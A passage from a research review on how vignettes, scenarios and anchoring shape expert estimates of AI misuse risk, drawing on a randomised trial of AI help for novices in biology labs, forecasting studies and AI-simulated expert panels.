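The students in the imagining experiments knew little about their subjects, whereas Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied experts making judgments in their own field in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Company heads and government planners were among those who took part in workshops for US transport agencies that had to choose between investments such as roads, railways and ports. Participants gave a recommendation on every investment for the next 30 years and said how confident they were in each. They then studied one scenario through a written narrative, a specially made video and a group discussion, and answered the same questions again. After seeing the other scenarios, they answered a third time.

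In the workshop at an ocean port, 288 of 404 answers changed after the first scenario, and the changes tended to match the group's judgement of each investment in that scenario. Where the group had judged an investment useful, 63% of the changed answers moved in favour of it, compared with 47% of changed answers overall. Where the group had judged it wasteful, 69% moved against it, compared with 53% overall. The questions were still about the next 30 years in general, so imagining one scenario had influenced the experts' view of the actual future.

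The workshops had no comparison group, and some answers would have changed anyway. The verdicts of "useful" and "wasteful" also came from the same experts, so someone whom the discussion had convinced of a railway's value could have voted it useful and then recommended it regardless of the scenario. No group saw a plain version of a scenario, so the results can't separate the effect of the video from the effect of the content.

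Average confidence at the port was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after all the scenarios, although most individual answers had changed. This differs from Kuhn and Sniezek's result and suggests that scenarios don't always make specialists more confident. Experts who were certain at the start changed only 37% of their answers after the first scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the lower rate may be partly an artefact, because someone already at the top of the scale can't become more confident.

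### How far this carries over to AI misuse

None of these experiments asked specialists about AI misuse, and the transport workshops are the closest to a vignette study. The workshops suggest that imagining a future can shift even experts' judgments, though settled opinions shift less. Few people can have settled opinions about attacks with AI systems that don't exist yet, so a panel on AI misuse may be more open to influence than the transport planners were. But specialists in biosecurity or ransomware have pictured disasters many times, so another vivid scenario may have little effect on their estimates.

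The size of the probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Carroll's students were predicting an election between two candidates, whereas experts on misuse often give estimates well below 1%. Suppose that imagining an event raises its judged probability from 50% to 55%. If the effect adds five percentage points everywhere, a risk of 0.3% becomes 5.3%, almost 18 times as high. If it multiplies the odds by a constant, 0.3% becomes only 0.37%. Only the first effect would seriously distort a harm survey, but an experiment with probabilities near 50% can't show which one is occurring.

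Business and transport forecasters can also check their estimates against data. A planner who has just imagined booming trade can look up last year's freight traffic, but a virologist has no record of AI-assisted epidemics to consult. This makes a story more likely to affect the virologist's estimate, though it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

### Possible remedies

The evidence for showing experts a second scenario, in which events go the other way, is poor. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, and on average in the transport workshops, it did not reduce people's confidence, and people may attend to whichever scenario fits recent events. A second scenario can also change the estimates people give under the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock-market index while assuming a best case or a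 worst case, which is the same kind of task as answering a vignette. Their forecasts under one scenario depended on whether they had also seen the opposite one, which should not have mattered because each forecast concerned a separate possible future.

It isn't obvious which forecasts were better. A contrast effect makes each case seem more extreme beside its opposite, which pushes the two answers apart. But people who merely suppose a fact is true tend to change their estimates too little, so pushing the answers further apart could improve them. Without a known right answer, nobody can tell when they are too far apart. An organiser who shows several capability levels to some experts and only one to others should at least not combine their answers as if both groups had done the same task.

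Asking experts for reasons the harm would not occur has better support. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report earlier findings that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they were completely certain of an answer, and that they were willing to bet money on such answers. Confidence depends heavily on the evidence for an answer, and asking for contrary reasons makes people look for evidence against it. For the hospital question, an expert might write that gangs prefer richer targets or that most hospitals would restore their systems within a day. A few reasons are probably enough. If people judge by how easily reasons come to mind, an expert who struggles to find a tenth may conclude that the harm is hard to argue against.

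This remedy can bias estimates in the opposite direction. On Koehler's account, an expert who explains why hospitals would cope must briefly assume that they do, and may then become too confident that they would. The expert could therefore write down reasons why hospitals would cope and reasons why they would not before giving a number.

A survey could also require experts to assign a probability to every outcome, with the total equal to 100%. This would have exposed the excess in Tetlock's exercise. But in ten studies where people predicted sports results and other people's preferences, Hu and Simmons (2019) found that rating every possible outcome usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. The total is worth checking, but a total of 100% doesn't show that the individual probabilities are right.

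Training seems more promising. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but also to avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

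The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44, those with scenario training 0.41 and those with probability training 0.40. Across the first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than untrained people, and those with probability training were more accurate still. So imagining many futures need not make forecasts worse, at least when people also learn what tends to go wrong. But the tournament's questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could usually find a record of similar events.

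Imagining a scenario can even make people's judgments more accurate. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research in which people became better at judging the risks of a pandemic when they imagined the consequences and also saw accurate information. A survey on hospital attacks could similarly state how many hospitals ransomware has closed in recent years, but there is no such figure for an AI system that nobody has built.

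The simplest remedy is to state precise conditions without a story. It removes nothing that the expert needs, because imagery that adds no facts doesn't change the event. But a bare condition can leave the expert unable to imagine the system at all, and then the estimate may barely move from the baseline. Concrete examples of the capability can help with this, provided they stop short of the harm. Compare these two descriptions:

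> An attacker types in a hospital's name and watches as the system tears through its defences. Within hours the wards are in darkness.

> Given a hospital's name, the system takes control of the office network in 40 of 100 cases. It can, for example, guess weak passwords and find outdated software. It usually fails where staff watch the network at night.

The second description gives a security expert more information to reason with, including a reason attacks might fail. It also leaves the expert to judge what happens on the wards, which is the survey question.

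## How well experts judge capabilities they have not seen

Even with a precise vignette that has no story in it, an expert must make three inferences. Suppose the vignette describes an AI system that outscores a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. To estimate the risk of an epidemic, a virologist first has to infer what else the system can do, such as choosing the next experiment. The virologist then has to infer what a person could achieve with the system's help, and finally how much harm would follow, which depends on who would attempt an attack and what would stop them.

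Experts lack a different kind of knowledge for each inference. A virologist knows what else a person with a given test score could do, because people usually learn to answer the test's questions by working in laboratories. An AI system learned to answer them another way, so its score is weaker evidence of its other abilities. The second inference requires knowing how novices perform without supervision, and a virologist may have watched only supervised students. Nobody has experience relevant to the third, because there has never been an AI-assisted epidemic.

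Experts can fill these gaps with what they know of the AI products they have used, but their estimates then depend on those products. After reading the same vignette, an expert who got a wrong answer from a free chatbot in 2024 may picture a slightly better version of that chatbot, while one who has just watched a new model solve a hard problem may picture a system that never fails.

### From a test to other abilities

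AI abilities are still uneven in late 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work. The agents received the evidence that the laboratory had at the time and had to propose the next step. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. Those criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative.

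One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without noticing, but a novice wouldn't know what to say. A virologist who tries a model could therefore get better results from it than the people in the vignette would.

The choice of test material can also mislead. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations. However, in a 2026 post for METR, which evaluates AI models, Righetti notes that scores on many benchmarks appear highly correlated across fields, so inferring one test score from another may be fairly safe. Inferring performance in real work is riskier, and that performance is what the two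 camps in the malware pilot disagreed about.

### The Active Site trial

The main check on the second inference is Active Site's randomised trial from the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The 153 novices, half of them from biological subjects, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

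Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Together, these tasks represent the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

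| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

In the top row, four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the internet group, so one more success with AI would have made the rates almost equal. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI cut a novice's chance of completing the core tasks to a quarter of what it was without AI, or that it raised that chance to 2.6 times as high.

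The intermediate results look better for AI. AI users did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users completed that task, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

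The table also contains an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. This is partly because participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. People who were good at one task also tended to be good at the others. An expert who estimated each task's rate correctly and then multiplied them would have underestimated the share who completed all three by a factor of more than five.

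*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier, much smaller laboratory studies. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. The other, with ten, found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had also made their own assumptions when deciding how many participants to recruit. The last two columns below are calculated from the medians.

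| Source | Internet only | With AI | Rise in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The virologists' medians were furthest from the result, the superforecasters' were closest, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups kept this order more than 75% of the time. Although this is decent evidence about the 77 people in the study, it is weak evidence about virologists in general.

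Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating novices. Their forecast was about 35 points too high for the AI group, but it was also 23 points too high for the internet group. The trial's planners overestimated novices too, even though they had run pilot tests and consulted experts. The planners also misjudged which tasks would be hard. They expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone.

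Which forecasters did best also depends on how one measures uplift. The virologists expected AI to make success 1.3 times as likely, which happens to match Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks. The superforecasters expected a doubling. The trial can't exclude either ratio, or even the overall forecast of 2.3, but it counts strongly against the predicted rise of 15 percentage points, because its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. An analyst who used the virologists' answers only as multipliers, and took the baseline from somewhere else, could have done reasonably well.

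### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices far more in a trial where all the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" than those with only the internet, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times as high.

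On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

Both trials used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the trials involved different kinds of work, but the users differed too. Some participants in the computer trial had experience testing AI models, whereas Active Site's novices had a four-hour introduction.

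Even at a computer, users didn't benefit from much of what the models could do. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49%, experts scored 33%, and novices with AI scored 25%. An expert told only that a model beats specialists on this test might reasonably, but wrongly, expect a novice with the model to beat them too.

The uplift also depended on what resources the comparison group had. On one long virology problem, people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the need for AI. A vignette that compares AI with "the internet" does not specify whether the novice has already found the right paper.

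### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The laboratory result has two main explanations, which lead to different estimates for better AI systems. The first is that novices lacked skills that text can't teach. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, improving the models' answers may change little. The second is that the models gave bad advice, which newer models might not do.

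Transcripts of the participants' conversations with AI support the second explanation for at least one task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) studied the DNA-assembly task, in which participants first had to choose materials, a step they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task successfully, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work.

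But many of those 56 had requested several options that included the right ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate for the lab work was 41% instead of 21%. Good advice may have a smaller effect than this suggests, because people who chose correctly may also have done the lab work more carefully.

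Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. The study tested the models' advice but did not observe new novices using it in a laboratory. No laboratory trial of novices using late-2026 models appears to have been published.

Only judgment and indirect evidence are available. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. This conclusion is based on Anthropic's own assessments and is not a measurement of how many more people would succeed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, published the same month, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great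 deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work than with work on a computer. But these researchers are professionals, who start from a much higher level than novices and may use AI differently.

Even a new trial would soon be out of date. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and developers released four leading models during it. The results came out six months after the last session. Domain experts will therefore usually have to extrapolate from a trial of older models to the system in the vignette.

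Experts must also judge whether a trial overstates or understates how much AI would help real users. Active Site gave participants equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But participants couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

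The choice of novices also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the Active Site trial, however, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, though few participants had much experience. An expert who reads "novices" in a vignette and thinks of biology graduates could be imagining a group that benefits much more than complete novices.

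### From laboratory success to an epidemic

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about the third inference. The researchers described hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models, then asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage.

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median chance of an outbreak |
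|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecasters' estimate of the risk rises only about fourfold when novices' success rate rises tenfold. The three estimates lie close to a straight line, with each additional 10 percentage points of success adding about 0.2 percentage points of risk. Extending the line to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. Taken at face value, this means that the forecasters attributed most of the present risk to sources other than novices, such as trained scientists, states or laboratory accidents, which the question also covered.

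Forecasters disagreed widely in the first survey, where the middle half of the estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best still disagreed widely about the risk. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%, and their median was 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%. Much of the disagreement about AI and epidemics must therefore be about who would attack and how an outbreak would spread, which a better description of the AI system would not resolve.

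### Forecasts that AI progress outran

The overestimate in the Active Site trial is unusual, because forecasts of AI progress itself have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

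Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September of that year. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Models also matched the virologists on their test about five years before most experts expected.

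Todd attributes part of the error to how people read low scores. When scores grow at a steady proportional rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A domain expert who sees a model score 4% may conclude the danger is many years away, even though about four more doublings would take the score past 60%.

AI's broader effects have followed its test scores less closely. Forecasters mostly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. But AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI's help both grew faster than superforecasters expected. So people don't always underestimate AI's performance on tests and overestimate its effects in the world.

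Superforecasters were the furthest off in Todd's record and the closest in the laboratory trial. A general habit of expecting little change would explain both results, because AI improved quickly in the first case and made little difference in the second. Neither result therefore shows how good superforecasters are at judging AI.

So far, experts have underestimated how soon AI would reach particular test scores, and in one trial they overestimated how much AI with such scores would help novices. These errors can offset each other in an overall forecast and so go unnoticed. For example, an expert might give a capability a 10% chance of arriving when 50% would be right, and put the chance of harm given the capability at 1.5% when 0.5% would be right. If the chance of harm without the capability is 0.2%, the expert's overall estimate is 0.33%, close to the correct 0.35%.

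Once the capability arrives, an analyst who keeps the expert's conditional estimate and replaces the 10% with 100% will report a risk of 1.5%, three times the correct figure. Sequential conditioning makes this update easy, which is normally an advantage, but the update corrects only the first error. A result such as Active Site's should therefore prompt researchers to ask the domain experts again.

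Experts can also overcorrect. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters gave a median of 7% for the AI group in a 2026 repeat and 11% for one in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%. That range is strikingly narrow, because chance alone would typically move the result in a group of 77 people by about three points in either direction, and nobody had yet tested the 2026 models with novices. The forecasters seem to have taken the 2025 result and added a little. If the 2026 models' better advice does carry over to lab work, their forecasts will have gone from too high to too low.

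### Demonstrations, transcripts and hands-on use

Organisers could try to improve experts' estimates by letting them use an AI system or watch it at work. The closest measured evidence comes from participants in the two trials. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limits rather than to the difficulty of the work.

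The internet group was in much the same position as an expert with a vignette, because it knew how hard the work was but could only imagine the AI tool. As the group came to expect more from AI, its judgment became less accurate on the core tasks, where AI made no measurable difference.

People who had used AI didn't reliably judge how much it helped either. The AI group grew its cells sooner and got further at nearly every step, yet thought less of AI by the end. Users notice wrong answers but can't see how the same eight weeks would have gone without the model. In the computer trial, people most often rated explanations and finding information as AI's most useful help, and only 12% chose detecting errors. But the analysis of their answers found that AI greatly increased the correction of major errors, which may account for more of the improvement than the explanations did.

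People in that trial were also badly overconfident, though using AI improved their calibration somewhat. When they said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. An expert who tries a model for an afternoon could form a firm opinion without learning much about what it does for other people.

Reading transcripts can correct a false explanation, as it did in the analysis of the DNA-assembly task, but that analysis didn't test whether it also improves forecasts. In the second survey, after the forecasters had learned the trial's result and seen one another's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk spanned a much narrower range. It is impossible to tell which of the two caused this, or whether the new estimates were more accurate.

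None of these studies gave some experts a demonstration and others only a written description, then compared their estimates with a known result. A demonstration also has to use an existing system. If the vignette describes a far more capable one, trying today's model could strengthen the expert's tendency to associate the described system with a familiar product, which the expert needs to set aside.

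## How vignettes are tested

Many vignettes are not properly tested until the panel reads them, when a misreading is hard to correct. In the malware pilot, two of the nine participants misread the questions, and the researchers found out only by talking to them afterwards. Talking to a few similar experts for an hour beforehand might have revealed the problem in time to reword the questions.

### Interviews and technical review

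The usual way to catch misreadings is to give a draft to a few people like the eventual panel and interview each of them as they answer. For the hospital vignette, the interviewer could ask:

- Without looking at the text, how would you describe the system?
- What can't it do?
- Who has it, and do hospitals have it too?
- What else did you assume to reach your number?
- Which single fact would change your number most?

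Answers to the last question show which details are worth adding. If three experts all want to know whether hospitals have the system, the vignette should say whether they do. More detail will help little if each expert names a different fact and none of those facts would change the estimate much.

A handful of interviews will probably catch common misreadings but can easily miss rarer ones. If a fifth of experts would misread a sentence, five interviews have a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and ten have an 89% chance. If only one expert in 20 would misread it, ten interviews have a 40% chance. Interviews also shrink the already small pool of experts available for the panel, because an expert who has helped to rewrite a vignette can no longer read it fresh.

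An AI specialist should also check the draft, because domain experts can't be expected to notice that a system is technically implausible or already exists. The rewritten hospital vignette, for example, describes a system that breaks into networks easily but is no better than the AI of 2025 at the rest of an attack. A specialist reading it in late 2026 would object, because current models have already carried out whole attacks on simulated networks. The specialist can also check whether several real systems fit the description. If two specialists disagree about whether a system meets the condition, they won't be estimating the probability of the same thing.

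### Testing the reviewer

Reviewers can miss errors too, and planting some is one way to test for this. Murray and colleagues did so with a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing twelve probabilities in their model of ransomware attacks without AI, changing three of the probabilities and rewriting the reasons given for them to match.

| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
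|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values, each time in the direction of the original. This is encouraging, but the researchers had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and they don't report how many of the nine genuine estimates also drew objections. A reviewer who objected to nine of the twelve at random would catch all three false ones 38% of the time. The false values were also 20 to 65 percentage points away from the originals, and the smallest change drew one of the mildest comments, so an error of five points might well have gone unnoticed.

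The test used baseline estimates, and nobody seems to have tried it on a vignette. Researchers could plant a contradiction in one of several drafts, such as describing a system that works without human help but needs its user to correct its mistakes. They should not warn the reviewer, and they should count false alarms as well as correct detections.

### Baselines and anchoring

Once the survey begins, researchers can measure how much a vignette's wording affects the answers by randomly assigning experts to different versions. If the groups are large enough, any consistent difference between their answers must come from the wording.

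A supplied baseline is a good candidate for this test because of anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates too close to a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. The wheel gave no information about Africa, but the medians differed by 20 points, or 36% of the distance between the two anchors.

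A baseline carries information, so experts should take some account of it. Participants in the malware pilot were given a baseline of 25%, and their final estimates for the easiest exercise ranged from 25.5% to 30%. They may have thought that such a weak AI system would hardly help, or they may have stayed close to the baseline because it was given to them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the baseline to half of the panel and asking the other half to estimate it themselves.

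The comparison should include each expert's multiplier, which is how many times as likely they think the system makes success, as well as the final figure. Suppose experts who receive the 25% baseline answer 30%, while those who set their own baseline at 50% answer 60%. Supplying the baseline has halved the final estimate, but the multiplier is 1.2 in both groups. An analyst could then take the baseline from past attacks and only the multiplier from the experts.

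### The order of capability levels

Experts who see all the levels together, in order of strength, can guess what pattern the researchers expect. Each answer also becomes an anchor for the next. An expert who has just written 40% may feel that 35% for a stronger system would look careless. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that the human participants' combined estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty. AI models playing experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task. The researchers suggest that seeing every task description at once may have led the human participants to give rising estimates.

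However, answers should rise anyway if each system can do everything the previous one can. Researchers can measure the effect of the format by showing the levels in random order and comparing different experts' first answers. Suppose experts who work upwards through five levels go from 30% to 70%, while experts who see only one level before answering say 35% for the lowest level and 50% for the highest. The rise is 40 points in the first format and 15 in the second, so most of the apparent effect of capability depends on seeing the levels side by side.

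An expert who sees only one capability level has nothing to compare it with and may not realise how capable the system is. In their guide to vignette experiments, Aguinis and Bradley (2014) distinguish designs in which each person sees one version, designs in which everyone sees the same set, and mixed designs in which different groups see different sets. A mixed design suits harm surveys well. Half of the panel could see the capability levels in ascending order and the other half in descending order, and every expert would still give estimates for all of them.

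Aguinis and Bradley also recommend making vignettes immersive, with video for example, so that people respond as they would in real life. This advice suits the organisational research they write for, such as a study of how managers treat their staff. It suits harm estimates less well, because experts have to judge a situation rather than react to it, and imagery may distort their judgment.

### A two-by-two experiment

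Nobody appears to have tested whether a narrative vignette changes experts' estimates of harm from AI. A simple experiment would combine two wordings with two capability levels and give each expert one of the four versions at random. The narrative version would have to contain exactly the same facts as the plain one, which interviews could check. The median estimates might look like this (the figures are invented):

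| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 2% | 6% |
| Narrative wording | 4% | 12% |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of capability, which triples the estimate in this example. Comparing the rows gives the effect of the story, which doubles it. The experiment also tests whether the story changes the effect of capability, and the result depends on whether that effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. The ratio is 3 under both wordings, but the difference grows from 4 percentage points to 8. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which measure they care about. Here, an analyst who used only the ratios could ignore the wording, but one who added up percentages would get twice the risk from the narrative version.

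A panel of nine can't run this experiment, because there would be only two or three people per version and experts disagree too much. Estimates that differ by large factors are easier to analyse as logarithms. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each half of the panel needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the logged estimates and δ is the logarithm of the effect. If the middle half of the answers spans a factor of ten, σ is about 0.74 in base-ten logarithms, and a doubling gives a δ of 0.30. Each half then needs about 97 people, so the whole experiment needs nearly 200. Detecting an equally large change in the multiplier would take four times as many. With nine people, the story would have to change estimates about 25-fold before the experiment could reliably detect it.

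These assumptions are optimistic. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts spanned a factor of 200, which would raise the number of people needed from nearly 200 to about 1,000. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on 272 experts, so large panels are possible, but domain experts who will spend weeks on a risk model are much harder to find.

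Asking each expert about both capability levels would reduce the number of experts needed, because people who give high answers tend to do so at every level. If the logarithms of the experts' two answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 20 people would be enough to detect a doubling in answers due to capability. The wording is harder to test this way, since an expert who sees both versions will recognise them as the same question. Several research groups could instead split their panels at random between a plain and a narrative wording and pool the results. Ten panels of 20 would provide the 200 people that no single study can recruit.

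### AI-simulated experts

Researchers can also test vignettes on AI models instructed to answer as specialists. Murray and colleagues gave a model five detailed profiles, including one of a "red team" leader who breaks into companies' networks at their request. The simulated experts gave higher estimates when the test tasks were harder. Their estimates also moved in the expected direction when the researchers varied the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences.

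Varying a vignette's assumptions is a useful way to test it. If describing a stronger defence doesn't change the estimates, the sentence about defences may be redundant, or readers may be overlooking it. Testing with people would require a new group for each change, whereas a simulated panel can assess each version with no memory of its earlier answers.

In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts matched people more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of gangs. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but those of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

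In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated both the malware pilot and the ransomware study with newly simulated panels. Each panel had five profiles, two rounds of estimates and an AI mediator that summarised the arguments between rounds. One panel ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of group A, the more worried of the two human groups, by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 16.6 between the two human groups. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from group A's by 12.8 points, mostly because they were higher. In earlier tests by Murray and colleagues, however, the simulated experts had resembled the more cautious human group. An organiser could therefore choose a model whose estimates resemble those of the experts on either side of the dispute.

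The choice of model mattered even more for quantities in the ransomware study. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI system:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts, as a multiple of the baseline | 1 | 6 | 4.2 | 79 |

The last row multiplies the medians, so it is only a rough guide. Even so, replacing one simulated panel with the other would change the estimated number of attacks almost 19-fold. The written reasons don't explain the gap, because both models' answers included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a shortage of victims.

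A simulated panel can also miss flaws in a vignette. On the malware pilot's 123-minute exercise, the two human groups averaged 30% and 39%, while the simulated panels gave 51% and 61%. Some of the people had realised that the exercise took a long time for reasons other than difficulty. The models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty.

### An ambiguity that a simulated panel exposed

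The most useful result in Lorenz and Fritz's study came from a disagreement between the human experts and the simulated panels about the size of the ransom. In the ransomware study's worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over an average of $550,000. The task was to estimate the average ransom across successful attacks. The human experts answered for victims who pay, with a median of $550,000 at the lowest capability level. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started instead from the average over all victims, which is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

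The simulated experts interpreted the question reasonably. But another part of the risk model already included the chance of payment, so using their answer would have counted it twice. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's estimate for the lowest level was within 6% of $550,000.

Nothing in the Claude panel's written reasons revealed the misreading. The reasons included only modest increases and better identification of valuable data, and the $165,000 appeared only in the models' intermediate reasoning. Human experts may also leave an assumption out of their written reasons, so the interviews should ask about assumptions directly.

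Feedback between rounds then made the error worse. The one Claude expert who had read the question as intended saw that its estimate of $575,000 was far above the others and lowered it to $275,000. The same could happen in a human panel if the only person who understands a question is also the most willing to compromise. Organisers should therefore look for separate clusters in the first-round answers before anyone discusses them.

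### What agreement with a simulated panel shows

When simulated and human experts agree, the vignette is at least clear enough for readers with very different backgrounds to reach similar numbers. The numbers may still be wrong, because the models were trained on the same reports and articles that experts read and may share their errors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two methods can't rule out that both are wrong. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that simulated experts lack empirical support, although many wanted researchers to investigate whether these could replace people.

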